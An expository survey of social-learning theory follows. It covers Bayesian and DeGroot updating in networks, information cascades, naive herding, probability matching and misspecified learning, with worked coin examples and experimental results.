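Under unanimity, Ana's belief would stay at 0.927 because she and Ben agree. A Bayesian in her position would become more confident, because she and Ben each know of one toss that the other has not yet heard about. She can infer that these tosses are unshared only because she remembers what both of them believed a week earlier.

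Molavi and colleagues describe a class of networks in which Bayesians always update by adding and subtracting log-odds from the whole history of reports. The condition is that whenever information can travel from one person to another along two or more routes that share no intermediate person, the second person must also hear the first directly. If everyone knows the network and knows that everyone is Bayesian, the weights on past reports then depend only on the network and the date, not on anyone's beliefs or signal distributions. The newest reports always have positive weights, but older ones may have negative ones.

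The four phone owners' network does not meet this condition. Dora's news reaches Ana through both Ben and Carla, but Ana does not hear Dora directly. If Ben and Carla both report bad news, Ana has no earlier report from Dora to subtract. To judge how likely the two reports are to share a source, she has to consider what signals each of the others might have received. With a direct link from Dora to Ana, the network would meet the condition.

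On some networks, Bayesian updating satisfies label neutrality, monotonicity and independence of irrelevant alternatives, and violates only imperfect recall among the axioms that lead to the log-linear rule. If all signals and priors are normally distributed, Bayesian updating also amounts to adding and subtracting log-odds in any network, but the weights depend on how precise each person's signals are. In other cases it can be much more complicated.

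### What Bayesian inference demands

A Bayesian's calculation is hard even if she knows the network and other people's signal distributions, because she has to reason about everyone whose evidence might have influenced her neighbours' reports. Not knowing the network or the distributions makes it harder.

*Bayesian Decision Making in Groups is Hard* (Hązła, Jadbabaie and colleagues, 2017) proves that this calculation is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. It remains NP-hard even when people reveal their exact beliefs and not only their actions. Approximating the answer is also NP-hard, because so is telling whether a Bayesian should be nearly certain of one state or of another.

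*Reasoning in Bayesian Opinion Exchange Networks Is PSPACE-Hard* (2018) strengthens the result for people who see only which of two actions the others choose. Computing a Bayesian's opinion in that model is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. This also holds for any useful approximation.

These results concern the hardest cases, and some networks are much easier. Hązła and colleagues describe a method in which an agent considers the combinations of signals that people might have received and eliminates those that don't fit what she has seen. If twenty people each receive one binary signal, there are about a million possible combinations. But in a transitive network, each agent also observes everyone her neighbours observe, so she never has to guess at sources she cannot see, and a modified version of the method runs in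 polynomial time.

Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri (2020), in *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks*, ran into this difficulty when they tried to model groups of only seven people making six rounds of guesses. Suppose a computer takes one second to work out what seven Bayesians would do if they all know that everyone is Bayesian. The same kind of enumeration would take four and a half hours if some of the seven might be following a simpler rule, and about 377 million years if everyone is Bayesian but allows for occasional mistakes by the others.

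### When messages change on the way

Unlimited computing power would not always help. In *The Fragility of Social Learning with Noisy Messages*, Jackson, Malladi and McAdams (2026) study a perfect Bayesian who hears about a state only through chains of people. The first person in each chain receives an independent signal, and each person passes on what she has heard, sometimes wrongly. Such distortion is common online. Jackson and colleagues cite a study in which a meme was reposted more than 470,000 times, with about 11% of copies changed.

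Suppose each message calls a phone either "good" or "bad". At every step, including the first signal, "bad" turns into "good" with probability u, and "good" into "bad" with probability d. If a message currently has probability P of being "good", that probability after the next step is u + (1 − u − d)P. Each step therefore multiplies the difference between what a good phone and a bad phone would produce by M = 1 − u − d. After T steps, the share of messages that read "good" is

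- [u + d Mᵀ]/(u + d) if the phone is good,
- [u − u Mᵀ]/(u + d) if it is bad.

If both error rates are 10%, these shares after twenty steps are 50.6% and 49.4%. A Bayesian who knows the error rates can still detect a difference this small if she hears enough chains. If no messages get lost, the number she needs grows in proportion to 1/M²ᵀ, which is about 7,500 in this example and increases by a factor of 1.56 with each further step.

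The listener may be unable to tell whether the phone is good if she doesn't know the error rates exactly. Suppose 50.6% of a very large number of messages read "good". The phone may be good and both error rates 10%, or it may be bad and people may turn "bad" into "good" 10.45% of the time instead of 10%. Both explanations predict the same share, so more messages won't help her choose between them. After ten steps, by contrast, people would have to turn "bad" into "good" about 14.4% of the time for a bad phone to produce the same share as a good one, and she may know enough to rule that out.

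Jackson and colleagues prove that if the listener is unsure of the ratio between the two error rates, her belief tends to her prior as the chains get longer, no matter how many chains she hears. This holds however narrow the range of ratios she considers possible, as long as she spreads her probability continuously over it. It also holds when people are more likely to pass on one kind of message than the other, so that the number of messages is itself evidence.

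The result does not contradict the theorem for Bayesians in a network, because agents in that theorem hear each other's exact beliefs and collect their own evidence, while Jackson and colleagues' listener has only distorted messages. She can still learn something if she is close to the sources. Knowing how far each message has travelled also helps, since she can learn about the error rates by comparing messages from different distances. People at different distances can end up with different beliefs even if they share a prior and reason perfectly.

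### Testing the two models on people

Earlier experiments gave mixed results. Chandrasekhar and colleagues cite one study in which results from three-person networks fit Bayesian behaviour and another in which people in four-person networks counted information twice. They ran their own experiment with 665 villagers in the Indian state of Karnataka in 2011 and repeated it in 2017 with 350 students at ITAM, a selective university in Mexico City.

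Subjects played in groups of seven. The experimenters chose at random between a bag with five yellow balls and two blue ones and a bag with the colours reversed. Each subject privately received one signal, which was correct with probability 5/7, and then guessed which bag had been chosen. In each later round, subjects saw all their neighbours' past guesses and guessed again. A game lasted six rounds on average. Every group played on three different networks. Each subject had a map of the network and earned money for a correct guess.

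Since subjects saw guesses and not beliefs, a DeGroot agent in this setting follows the majority of her own and her neighbours' last guesses. The main test uses what Chandrasekhar and colleagues call a *clan*, a group in which everyone has at least as many links inside the group as outside it. If all members of a clan follow the majority, they never change their guesses once they all agree. For example, if a member has three neighbours inside the clan and three outside, at least four of the seven guesses she counts, including her own, will match the clan's. Bayesians can still change their guesses after agreeing because they consider what new information a neighbour's guess reveals.

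The table shows how often subjects behaved in ways that distinguish the models. One neighbour is *better informed* than another if she sees everyone the other sees and at least one more person.

| Behaviour | Prediction | India | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clan keeps a wrong guess that Bayesians would have changed | DeGroot: 100% | 94.6% | 30.3% |
| Subject fails to copy a better-informed neighbour | All Bayesian: 0% | 82.9% | 54.5% |
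| Subject responds to a neighbour who can have no news for her | Bayesian: 0% | 93.1% | 61.4% |
| Subject could know which signal was more common, but switches as DeGroot predicts | Bayesian: 0% | 94.5% | 60.0% |

Chandrasekhar and colleagues then estimated the share of Bayesians in a mixed population that best explains all the guesses. It was 10% in India (standard error 13 percentage points) and 50% in Mexico (standard error 18). The Indian data are therefore consistent with no Bayesians, while the Mexican share could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 85%. A second method, which analyses each person's choices separately, gave 10% in India and 40% in Mexico, but the standard error for Mexico was so large that the share there could also be zero.

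The estimates assume that there are only two types of people, so someone who follows a third rule is counted as whichever type she resembles. Both models predict that a subject's second-round guess will follow the majority of what she has seen, but about 13% of these guesses went against it. The Bayesians in the model do not allow for such mistakes by others, because the calculation would take too long. By the fourth round, 58% of sessions had reached a point that these Bayesians would have considered impossible, so the second method uses only the first three rounds. The villagers and students differed in much more than education, and their experiments were six years apart, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of education.

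Agranov, Gillen and Persitz (2024) correct the prediction about copying in *A Comment on "Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks"*. They show that a Bayesian should not always copy a better-informed neighbour, because news may reach both of them at once through a third person, and by copying she would then use it one round late. She can safely copy only a neighbour who is also better informed than all her other neighbours. The corrected prediction differs from the original at only one position in one of the three networks, and the experimental results are unchanged.

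Because each subject received only one signal, the experiments do not test whether people learn from continuing evidence, but they suggest that sharing guesses spreads information much less well than sharing beliefs. Chandrasekhar and colleagues prove that in large networks where nobody has more than a fixed number of neighbours, both Bayesians who exchange guesses and DeGroot agents who average exact beliefs end up favouring the truth. But if some people follow the majority guess and the share of the population in small clans does not shrink to zero as the network grows, neither does the share of people who stay wrong forever. They also simulated majority-following on the real social networks of 75 Indian villages, with signals that were right 60% of the time. On average, between a fifth and a quarter of the villagers got stuck on the wrong answer.

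## Agents who act once, in sequence, and see only earlier actions

In the herding models of 1992, each person receives one signal and acts once, and later people see only her action. Even perfect Bayesians can stop learning after a few actions, although new signals keep arriving.

### How a rational herd forms

Suppose people in a queue pass along the coin from the earlier examples, which is equally likely to be kind A (heads with probability 0.7) or kind B (heads with probability 0.3). Each person tosses it once in private, then announces a guess about its kind. Everyone hears all the earlier guesses and wants to guess correctly. The coin is in fact kind A.

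The first person's guess follows her toss. If the second person's toss points the other way, the evidence is balanced, and we assume that she follows her own toss. The first two guesses therefore reveal the first two tosses. If the guesses differ, the tosses cancel out and the third person is in the same position as the first. If both guesses are A, the odds on A are (7/3)², or 5.44 to 1. A tail would lower them only to 2.33 to 1, so the third person guesses A whatever she tosses. The fourth person learns nothing from that guess, so she also guesses A whatever she tosses, as does everyone after her.

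Learning stops as soon as one guess leads the other by two. Two people starting from a balanced record both guess A with probability 0.49 and both guess B with probability 0.09. Otherwise their guesses cancel, and the next pair starts from a balanced record again. The herd is therefore wrong with probability 0.09/0.58, or 15.5%, and it begins after an average of 3.4 guesses. People still do better than they would alone, since a single toss misleads 30% of the time. But if they could see each other's tosses, they would eventually become certain of A.

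Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, distinguish a *herd*, in which everyone acts alike from some point on, from an *information cascade*, in which people's best action does not depend on their private signals. In their survey, someone facing a tie tosses a fair coin instead of following their private signal. The second guess is then weaker evidence, but two guesses of A still start a cascade, and the chance of a wrong herd rises to 24.7%.

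A rational herd never becomes very confident. After a thousand consecutive guesses of A, the odds on A are still 5.44 to 1, because everyone knows that only the first few guesses contained information. If someone then tossed a tail in public, the odds would fall to 2.33 to 1. A person who privately tossed another tail would be back at even odds and guess B, so guesses would become informative again. Bikhchandani and colleagues use this fragility to explain why fads can end abruptly. They also cite evidence that patients waiting for a transplant refuse good kidneys because earlier patients in the queue refused them.

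### Bounded and unbounded signals

A martingale argument also gives the chance of a wrong herd. Suppose A is true and an onlooker hears the guesses but sees no tosses. Her odds of B to A are a martingale that starts at 1 and ends at 9/49 in a correct herd or 49/9 in a wrong one. Their average must stay at 1, so the probability of a wrong herd is 0.155.

With other signals too, the same odds are never negative, so by the martingale convergence theorem they settle at a finite number, and the onlooker cannot become certain of B. If they settle at a positive number, new actions must have stopped changing them, which means that people act almost the same way whatever their signals. This can happen if the public evidence outweighs the strongest possible private signal. If private signals have no maximum strength, some signal can always outweigh the public evidence, so actions always reveal something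 about people's signals. The odds can then settle only at zero, where the onlooker is certain of the truth.

Smith and Sørensen (1996), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, proved that wrong herds can arise if and only if private signals are *bounded*, meaning that there is a limit to how far one signal can move a person who starts at even odds. A toss of the coin is bounded, since it cannot move her belief outside 0.3 to 0.7. When there are two states, a measurement with normally distributed error is unbounded, because an extreme enough reading can outweigh any finite odds.

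With unbounded signals, a single dissenter can overturn a long herd on the wrong action. She knows everything known to an onlooker who sees only the actions, and she also has her own signal. The onlooker should therefore think her action more likely right than wrong, even if a thousand people before her chose otherwise. A wrong action would turn the onlooker's belief against the truth, so once that belief favours the truth for good, every later action must be correct.

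Smith and Sørensen also distinguish herds from cascades. With some bounded signals, herds must form but cascades may never start. Once a herd forms, everyone acts alike forever, although each person could have received a signal that would have made her act differently. In the published version, Smith and Sørensen (2000) let people have different preferences. Beliefs may then settle at a point where the record of actions does not show conclusively what is true, and people with the same preferences continue to split between two actions.

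More finely graded actions make wrong herds rarer even if signals are bounded. In *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings*, Eyster and Rabin (2010) consider two equally likely states and n + 1 evenly spaced actions between 0 and 1, from which each person picks the one closest to her belief. If the strongest signal against a state lowers her belief in it from 0.5 to r, the chance of herding on that state when it is false is at most

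[r/(1 − r)] × 1/(2n − 1).

For r = 0.05, the limit is about 5% with two actions and 1% with four. With more actions to choose from, people need stronger public evidence before their own signals stop affecting what they do.

Unbounded signals are a demanding requirement when there are more than two states. For example, if a measurement has mean −1, 0 or 1 depending on the state, no reading can make someone nearly certain of the middle state. But high readings strongly favour it over the lower state, and low readings strongly favour it over the higher one. *Observational Learning with Ordered States* (Kartik, Lee and Rappoport, 2021) shows that signals of this kind are enough for learning if people's preference between any two actions changes direction at most once as the state rises.

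Sato and Shimizu (2026), in *Value of Information in Social Learning*, show that more informative private signals can make later people in a queue worse off, because they can reduce what those people learn from earlier actions. One informative source can be better than another for everyone in every decision problem only if its signals are unbounded. The coin example is an exception. With binary signals and two actions, an action reveals either the whole signal or nothing about it, and more accurate signals almost never hurt anyone. If the coin landed on its more common side 80% of the time, the probability of a wrong herd would fall from 15.5% to 5.9%.

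### Counting early signals again and again

A rational person in the queue has to work out which guesses were informative. Eyster and Rabin study people who skip this step and treat every earlier action as if it reflected only the actor's own signal. In the coin example, these naive people make the same guesses as rational ones, because both follow their own toss until one guess leads by two. But naive people's confidence keeps growing. After twenty guesses of A in a row, they think they have learned of twenty heads and put the odds on A at about 23 million to one, so a public tail or two would no longer restart learning.

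Naive inference also produces wrong herds in settings where rational people always learn. Suppose each person announces her exact belief and signals can have any strength. A rational person combines her own signal with only the latest announcement, because it already contains all the earlier evidence. A naive person adds the log-odds of all the earlier announcements to those from her own signal. The third person then counts the first signal twice, once from the first announcement and once from the second. The fourth counts the first signal four times and the second signal twice. For the tenth person, the first signal has a weight of 256, half of the total weight of all ten signals.

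Let Pₜ be the sum of the log-odds announced before person t, and sₜ the log likelihood ratio of her signal. She announces Pₜ + sₜ, so the sum for the next person is

Pₜ₊₁ = 2Pₜ + sₜ.

This is the same recursion as for the lone agent who doubled her log-odds before each new toss, so early signals dominate here too. Dividing Pₜ by 2^(t−1) gives s₁/2 + s₂/4 + s₃/8 + …, which converges to a random number V. People become certain of one state if V is positive and of the other if V is negative. Eyster and Rabin prove that V has the wrong sign with positive probability, even though strong signals for the truth keep arriving.

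Their original proof that beliefs always reach certainty had a gap. It showed that the scaled sum does not stay at exactly zero for long, but a sequence of nonzero numbers can still converge to zero. Sánchez Peña (2026), in *E-comment on "Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings"*, closes the gap by showing that the limit V is zero with probability zero. V is the sum of s₁/2, which has a continuous distribution, and an independent remainder, so V also has a continuous distribution.

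In Eyster and Rabin's simulations of one such setting, naive people became certain of the wrong state about 11% of the time. By the tenth person, 11% of naive beliefs gave the true state a probability of at most 0.05, compared with 0.2% of rational beliefs. Naive people also reached extreme beliefs sooner than rational people. If a naive group stays moderately confident in a state for a long time, that state is probably false, because only a steady flow of contrary signals could have kept the group's confidence from growing.

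Observing others can make naive people worse off on average, which never happens to rational people. Eyster and Rabin's clearest example has three people who take turns forever and receive a new signal each time. Each would learn the truth by ignoring the other two, but if they listen naively, all three may become certain of something false. Later signals may never outweigh the early ones, as under a log-linear rule whose weights add up to more than 1.

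### Sparse and dense networks

If naive people saw fewer of their predecessors, they would count the early signals less often. In *Network structure and naive sequential learning* (Dasaratha and He, 2020), each person adds the log-odds from her own signal to a weighted sum of the log-odds her predecessors announced. Dasaratha and He define an early person's influence on a later one as the early person's signal's share of the total weight on all signals in the later person's log-odds. As long as late people have some connection to early ones, the group learns the truth if and only if each person's influence on those far behind her tends to zero.

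Few networks meet this condition. It fails whenever all but finitely many people give their predecessors a total weight of at least 1 + ε, for some fixed ε above zero. Suppose each person gives weight δ to the person just before her, δ² to the one before that, and so on. The group learns only if δ = 1/2, when the total weight approaches 1 and all past signals count equally. If δ is larger, the earliest signals dominate, and if it is smaller, old signals fade too quickly for evidence to build up.

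If everyone instead gives the same weight q to every predecessor, each signal counts 1 + q times as much as the next one, apart from the very latest. When signals are normally distributed with mean 1 or −1 and standard deviation σ, adding up this geometric series gives the exact probability that the group becomes certain of the wrong state:

Φ(−(1/σ)√((q + 2)/q)),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Suppose σ = 2, so that someone who uses only her own signal is wrong 31% of the time. The group ends up wrong with probability 19% if q = 1, 17% if q = 0.75 and 7% if q = 0.25. Smaller weights always reduce the risk in the long run, but they slow down learning among the early people. At q = 0 nobody learns from anyone, and 31% of people are wrong however long the queue is.

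Dasaratha and He find that two groups who listen mainly to their own members are less likely to become certain of the wrong state than two well-mixed groups with the same total weights. Such separated groups eventually agree if people announce their exact beliefs, but if people reveal only which of two actions they chose, one group may choose one action forever and the other group the opposite. Each newcomer sees many people choosing each action but gives more weight to her own group.

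In *An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning*, Dasaratha and He (2019) tested the effect of network density on 1,040 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Subjects guessed between two equally likely states in sequences of 40, using normally distributed signals with σ = 2. Each subject saw each predecessor's guess with probability 25% in 130 sparse networks and 75% in 130 dense ones. Subjects knew this probability but not the full network. Each took part in ten sequences, always at the same position, and earned 25 cents per correct guess. Before collecting data, Dasaratha and He chose the accuracy of the last eight subjects in each sequence as their main measure.

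| | Sparse | Dense |
|---|---|---|
| Last eight subjects' guesses that were right | 77.9% | 73.3% |
| Gain over using only one's own signal | 8.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Right when the last eight went against their own signal | 81.9% | 71.3% |
| Right among subjects 10 to 20 | 72.2% | 73.2% |
| Naive model's prediction for subject 40 | 88.1% | 77.7% |

The gain from seeing others was twice as large in sparse networks as in dense ones (p = 0.024). Rational play cannot explain the difference, because a rational fortieth subject in a dense network would be right at least 97.5% of the time, which leaves almost no room for a sparse network to do better. The naive model correctly predicts the direction of the difference and the slight advantage of dense networks earlier in the sequence. But it overstates how accurate the last subjects were, partly because subjects relied on their own signals much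 more than the model assumes.

A follow-up experiment with 624 subjects makes it unlikely that subjects in dense networks did worse because they had too many guesses to process. The first 32 people in each sequence saw nobody's guesses, so their guesses were independent given the state. Later subjects were right 72.5% of the time when they had a 75% chance of seeing each of these guesses, and 68.2% of the time when the chance was 25%. Seeing more guesses therefore helped when the guesses did not repeat the same information. The results are consistent with people neglecting such repetition, but they do not show whether people neglect it completely or only in part.

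### Guessing with probability equal to belief

In *Sequential Naive Learning*, Arieli, Babichenko and Mueller-Frank (2021) describe a simple rule that leads to the truth even when signals are bounded and people see only how often each action has occurred, without the order. In the coin example, each person takes three steps:

1. She sets her prior belief in A equal to the share of earlier guesses that were A.
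2. She updates this prior with her own toss by Bayes' rule.
3. She guesses A with a probability equal to her updated belief, and B otherwise.

The first step applies the idea behind DeGroot averaging to actions. Psychologists and economists call the third step *probability matching* and have often observed it in laboratory experiments. The queue must start with at least one guess of each kind, because a share of 0 or 1 would give a prior that no evidence could change.

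Suppose six of the ten guesses so far were A. The next person's prior is 0.6. Heads raises her belief to 0.778 and tails lowers it to 0.391, and she guesses A with that probability. Since A is true, the overall chance that she guesses A is

0.7 × 0.778 + 0.3 × 0.391 = 0.662.

This is higher than the current share of 0.6. If B were true, the chance would be 0.507, which is lower. The chance that the next guess is correct is always higher than the current share of correct guesses, because a Bayesian's belief in the true state rises on average and the third step uses her belief as the probability of her guess.

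The proof treats the guesses as balls in an urn. Each new guess adds a ball, and the chance that it is an A ball depends on the current share x of A balls. The t-th ball moves the share by about 1/t, so the share's expected rise is about 1/t times the lean. If the share settled strictly between 0 and 1, the lean would stay above some positive number. The expected rises would then add up to infinity, because the sum of 1/t is infinite, but the share cannot rise above 1. It must therefore settle at 0 or 1.

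The share of A guesses cannot settle at 0 either. When A guesses are very rare, the chance that the next guess is A is about 1.76 times their current share, so the number of A guesses grows proportionally faster than the total number of guesses. Arieli and colleagues use general results about urns to make this argument rigorous. With probability 1, the share of correct guesses and each new person's chance of being right both tend to 1.

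Rational people in the same queue settle permanently on the wrong guess in 15.5% of cases. Once the evidence from earlier guesses is strong enough, they make the same guess whatever their own toss shows, so later people learn nothing from it. A person who matches probabilities is always somewhat more likely to guess A after heads than after tails, so each guess still gives some information about the toss.

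Arieli and colleagues prove that, if people form their priors from action shares, probability matching is the only choice rule that leads to the truth for every informative signal structure. A different rule might, for example, make people guess A more than 60% of the time when their belief in A is 0.6 or slightly lower. If signals are weak enough, a person whose prior is close to 0.6 still has a belief close to 0.6 after her signal, so she is more likely to guess A than B even when B is true. This can keep the share of A guesses from falling to zero.

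The usual choice rule, which picks whichever state seems more likely, fails in this way. If the coin landed on its more common side only 51% of the time, the first toss would determine every later guess. Heads would raise the share of A guesses from 1/2 to 2/3, and A would then seem more likely even after a tail. The herd would be wrong 49% of the time. Other rules may work for a given kind of signal, and Arieli and colleagues expect that any rule close enough to probability matching does.

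The method works even if people have different kinds of signals and each understands only their own, as long as everyone's signals are at least somewhat informative. It also works with any finite number of states if each state has one correct action.

Arieli and colleagues prove that if people instead use Eyster and Rabin's naive prior, no choice rule can lead to the truth under any informative signal structure, provided that no signal reveals the state with certainty. The naive prior depends on how many more guesses one state received than the other, not on each state's share of the guesses. If 510 of 1,000 guesses were A, a prior based on the share would be 0.51, but the naive person sees 20 more heads than tails and again puts the odds at 23 million to one.

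The proof shows that a false state's lead can sustain itself. For people to learn at all, they must almost always choose a state when they are almost certain of it. Once a false state's lead is large enough, the lead therefore holds up at least as well as a random walk that moves up with probability 3/4 and down with probability 1/4. Such a walk has a 2/3 chance of never falling below its starting point, so the false state can stay ahead forever.

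Probability matching makes a person less likely to guess correctly. Suppose 95% of earlier guesses were A and she tosses a tail, which leaves her with a belief of 0.89 in A. She expects to be right 89% of the time if she simply guesses A, but only 81% of the time if she matches probabilities. Later people benefit from her matching because they can infer something about her toss from her guess, but she gains nothing from informing them. Arieli and colleagues suggest that this benefit to others may help to explain why probability matching is so common. However, the benefit is a weak basis for predicting how self-interested people will behave, since each of them would do better by letting others randomise.

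### How slowly people learn from actions

Learning from actions can be very slow even when it succeeds. *The Speed of Sequential Asymptotic Learning* (Hann-Caruthers, Martynov and Tamuz) studies rational people with unbounded signals and two possible actions. If the signals were public, an onlooker's log-odds on the truth would grow in proportion to the number of people. When she sees only actions, her log-odds divided by that number always tend to zero, so the probability she gives the false state falls more slowly than exponentially.

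This is because correct actions become less informative as confidence grows. Each further action that follows the herd raises an observer's log-odds by roughly the probability that an agent would have broken with the herd if the other state were true. Once the public evidence is strong, only a very extreme signal would make an agent do that.

With normally distributed signals, the onlooker's log-odds grow like (2√2/σ)√(log t). If σ = 2, the formula gives about 5.3 after a million actions. Eleven public signals would provide as much evidence on average. The probability that person t acts wrongly falls barely faster than 1/t, and the expected time until the last mistake is infinite.

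These results depend on how rare strong signals are. When strong signals are common enough, dissenters break wrong herds sooner. Hann-Caruthers and colleagues show that the expected time until the last mistake can then be finite. They also construct signals for which the log-odds grow almost in proportion to the number of people, but always more slowly than that.

Arieli and colleagues prove that probability matching leads to the truth but not how fast, and the coin example suggests that it can be even slower. When 60% of guesses are A, the next guess leans towards the truth by 6.2 percentage points, but when 99% are A, it leans by less than 0.01 points. Near agreement, this tendency is proportional to the square of the share of wrong guesses, so that share falls roughly like 1/log t. Once there are many guesses and chance hardly matters, reducing the wrong share from 10% to 5% takes more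 than a million times as many guesses as have already been made. Rational people would sometimes herd on the wrong answer, but over any realistic number of people they could still be right more often than probability matchers.

### Chains in which people pass on estimates

A confident person's actions reveal little about her latest signal, and something similar happens when people pass on numerical estimates. *On Word-of-Mouth and Private-Prior Sequential Social Learning* (Da Col, Rojas and Krishnamurthy, 2025) studies a chain of people who track a changing quantity. In each period, the first person measures it with some error, and each later person receives a noisy version of her predecessor's estimate. Everyone updates optimally and knows how much weight the others give to new information.

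Da Col and colleagues compare two arrangements. With private priors, each person starts the next period from her own last estimate and removes her prior from the message she sends. With word of mouth, everyone adopts the last person's estimate as the common prior for the next period. They relate the word-of-mouth arrangement to generative models trained on earlier models' output.

The common prior makes the last person's estimates more accurate and the first person's less accurate. Suppose there are two people, the quantity keeps 90% of its value from one period to the next, and all random disturbances have variance 1. Replacing private priors with the common one then raises the variance of the first person's error from 0.60 to 0.67 and lowers the last person's from 1.35 to 1.24.

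The first person loses because she must replace her own good estimate with a poorer one. But her prior is now less precise, so she gives more weight to her new measurement. Her message then varies more with that measurement, while the noise added in transmission stays the same, so the last person can learn more from it.

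## Overreaction, underreaction and wrong models of the signals

Most of the network results assume that agents handle their own signals correctly, but people may react to their signals too strongly or too weakly, or have a wrong model of what produces them. A lone agent can learn despite many such errors, and if her model of the signals is wrong, underreaction can even improve her forecasts. In a group whose members receive no new evidence of their own, much smaller errors can lead everyone to a false belief.

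### Stopping short of the Bayesian posterior, or overshooting it

Epstein, Noor and Sandroni (2010), in *Non-Bayesian Learning*, study an agent who responds to each signal by the rule

new belief = (1 − γ) × old belief + γ × Bayesian posterior.

She is a Bayesian if γ = 1, underreacts if γ is below 1, and overreacts if γ is above 1. For example, suppose she believes with probability 0.5 that her coin is of kind A, and Bayes' rule would raise this to 0.7 after a head. She moves to 0.6 if γ = ½ and to 0.9 if γ = 2.

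Suppose an agent's model of the signals is correct, her prior on the true state is positive, and γ never falls below some positive level. The value of γ may change over time but must not depend on the signal she is about to see. Epstein and colleagues prove that if she always underreacts, her forecasts of the next signal become correct with probability 1. If she sometimes or always overreacts, her forecasts become correct with positive probability, but in some cases she may instead become certain of a false state.

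The proof for underreaction uses Gibbs' inequality again. Signal s multiplies her belief in the true state θ* by

1 − γ + γ ℓ(s | θ*)/m(s),

where m(s) is the probability she had forecast for s. If γ is at most 1, this factor is a weighted average of 1 and the Bayesian factor, so its logarithm is at least γ times the logarithm of the Bayesian factor. The average of that logarithm is never negative. The logarithm of her belief in the truth is therefore a submartingale, and since it can't exceed zero, it converges to a finite limit. Her belief in the truth cannot fade away.

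If γ is above 1, the weight 1 − γ is negative and the inequality no longer holds. The agent's belief in the truth is still a submartingale, and its expected rise is γ times a Bayesian's, but its logarithm may fall on average. In an example from Epstein and colleagues, the agent thinks a fair coin is either fair or biased towards tails. Suppose a biased coin would land heads with probability 0.4, and she is almost certain that the coin is biased. The table shows how her small belief that it is fair changes.

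| γ | Factor after heads | Factor after tails | Average rise in belief | Average change in log-belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 1.125 | 0.917 | 2.1% | +0.015 |
| 1 (Bayes) | 1.25 | 0.833 | 4.2% | +0.020 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.667 | 8.3% | 0 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.5 | 12.5% | −0.067 |

With γ = 3, a head and a tail together multiply her belief in the truth by 1.75 × 0.5 = 0.875. Heads and tails are about equally common in the long run, so this belief shrinks towards zero, even though rare runs of heads keep its average rising. In this example, the drift changes direction at γ = 2, however strong the imagined bias. Epstein and colleagues conjecture that mild overreaction is harmless in general.

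The submartingale property also limits how often she becomes certain of the wrong answer. In this example her belief in the truth converges to 0 or 1, and its expected limit is at least her prior. So if she starts with a belief of 0.9 that the coin is fair, she becomes certain that it is biased at most 10% of the time. The original proof put the probability of this mistake at one half or more. A published correction withdraws that figure and proves only that the probability is positive.

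By contrast, an agent who overreacts by raising every likelihood ratio to a power above 1 still learns the truth, because this enlarges her upward and downward steps in log-odds by the same proportion. If she instead overshoots in probabilities, overreaction enlarges decreases in the logarithm of a small belief more than increases. Bohren and Hauser (2021), in *Learning with Heterogeneous Misspecified Models*, conclude from this contrast that the effect of overreaction depends on how one models it.

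Underreaction can also lead to a false belief if its strength depends on the signal. Suppose the same agent responds fully to tails but only half as much as she should to heads. When she is nearly certain of the bias, a head multiplies her belief in the truth by 1.125 and a tail multiplies it by 0.833, so one of each reduces it by a factor of about 0.94. She can therefore become certain that a fair coin is biased without ever overreacting to a toss.

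### How often people misread or miss signals

In *How much do we learn?*, Aydogan, Baillon and colleagues (2025) measured both confirmation bias and conservatism, a general tendency to underreact to signals. They started from Rabin and Schrag's 1999 model of confirmation bias, in which people sometimes misread a signal that contradicts their current view as one that supports it. They added conservatism by assuming that people also act as if they had missed some signals, and showed how to identify the two biases from choices. In their experiment, subjects misread 19% of the signals that contradicted their priors and acted as if they had missed 28% of all signals.

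Only the misreading threatens long-run learning. If Ana misses 28% of her tosses at random, she learns 28% more slowly, but the tosses she notices still favour the truth. Suppose instead that she leans towards B when A is true, and reads 19% of heads as tails. If a coin of kind A lands heads with probability 0.7 and one of kind B with probability 0.3, she still reads 57% of tosses as heads, and her belief drifts back towards A. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, she reads only 48.6% as heads, so her belief drifts further towards B, and she may become certain of it. The measured rate of misreading is therefore enough to block learning when signals are weak, if it persists over long sequences.

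### When every candidate is wrong

An agent's model is *misspecified* if none of the signal distributions she considers is the true one. Berk showed in 1966 that a Bayesian's belief then concentrates on the candidate with the lowest relative entropy from the truth, if that candidate is unique.

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.6, but Ana considers only 0.5 and 0.8. The relative entropy of the truth with respect to each candidate is

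- 0.6 log(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.5) = 0.020 for 0.5,
- 0.6 log(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.2) = 0.105 for 0.8.

Her log-odds for 0.5 against 0.8 grow by the difference, 0.085 per toss on average. After a hundred tosses, the odds are typically over 4,000 to 1. She becomes certain that the coin is fair and keeps forecasting heads with probability 0.5, although 60% of her tosses are heads.

The candidate closest to the truth in relative entropy can differ from the one closest in numerical value. If the true probability of heads were 0.655, Ana would settle on 0.5 even though 0.8 is numerically closer. The 0.8 candidate gives tails a probability of only 20%, so each tail counts heavily against it. The two candidates are equally close in relative entropy when the true probability is about 0.661.

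### How caution can beat Bayes' rule

If Ana gave 0.5 a probability of 2/3 and 0.8 a probability of 1/3, she would forecast heads with probability 0.6, which is correct. A Bayesian cannot stay at this mixture, because her evidence keeps moving her beliefs towards one candidate. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* shows that an agent settles at the mixture if she underreacts more and more as her evidence grows.

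She uses the rule of Epstein and colleagues, but γ depends on the number n of signals she has seen and shrinks towards zero. The values of γ must sum to infinity, so that she never effectively stops learning, and they must shrink faster than 1/log n, so that the noise in individual signals averages out. Both γ = 1/n and γ = 1/√n meet these conditions. Experiments give this pattern some support. In a review, Benjamin found that people underreact more when they have more observations.

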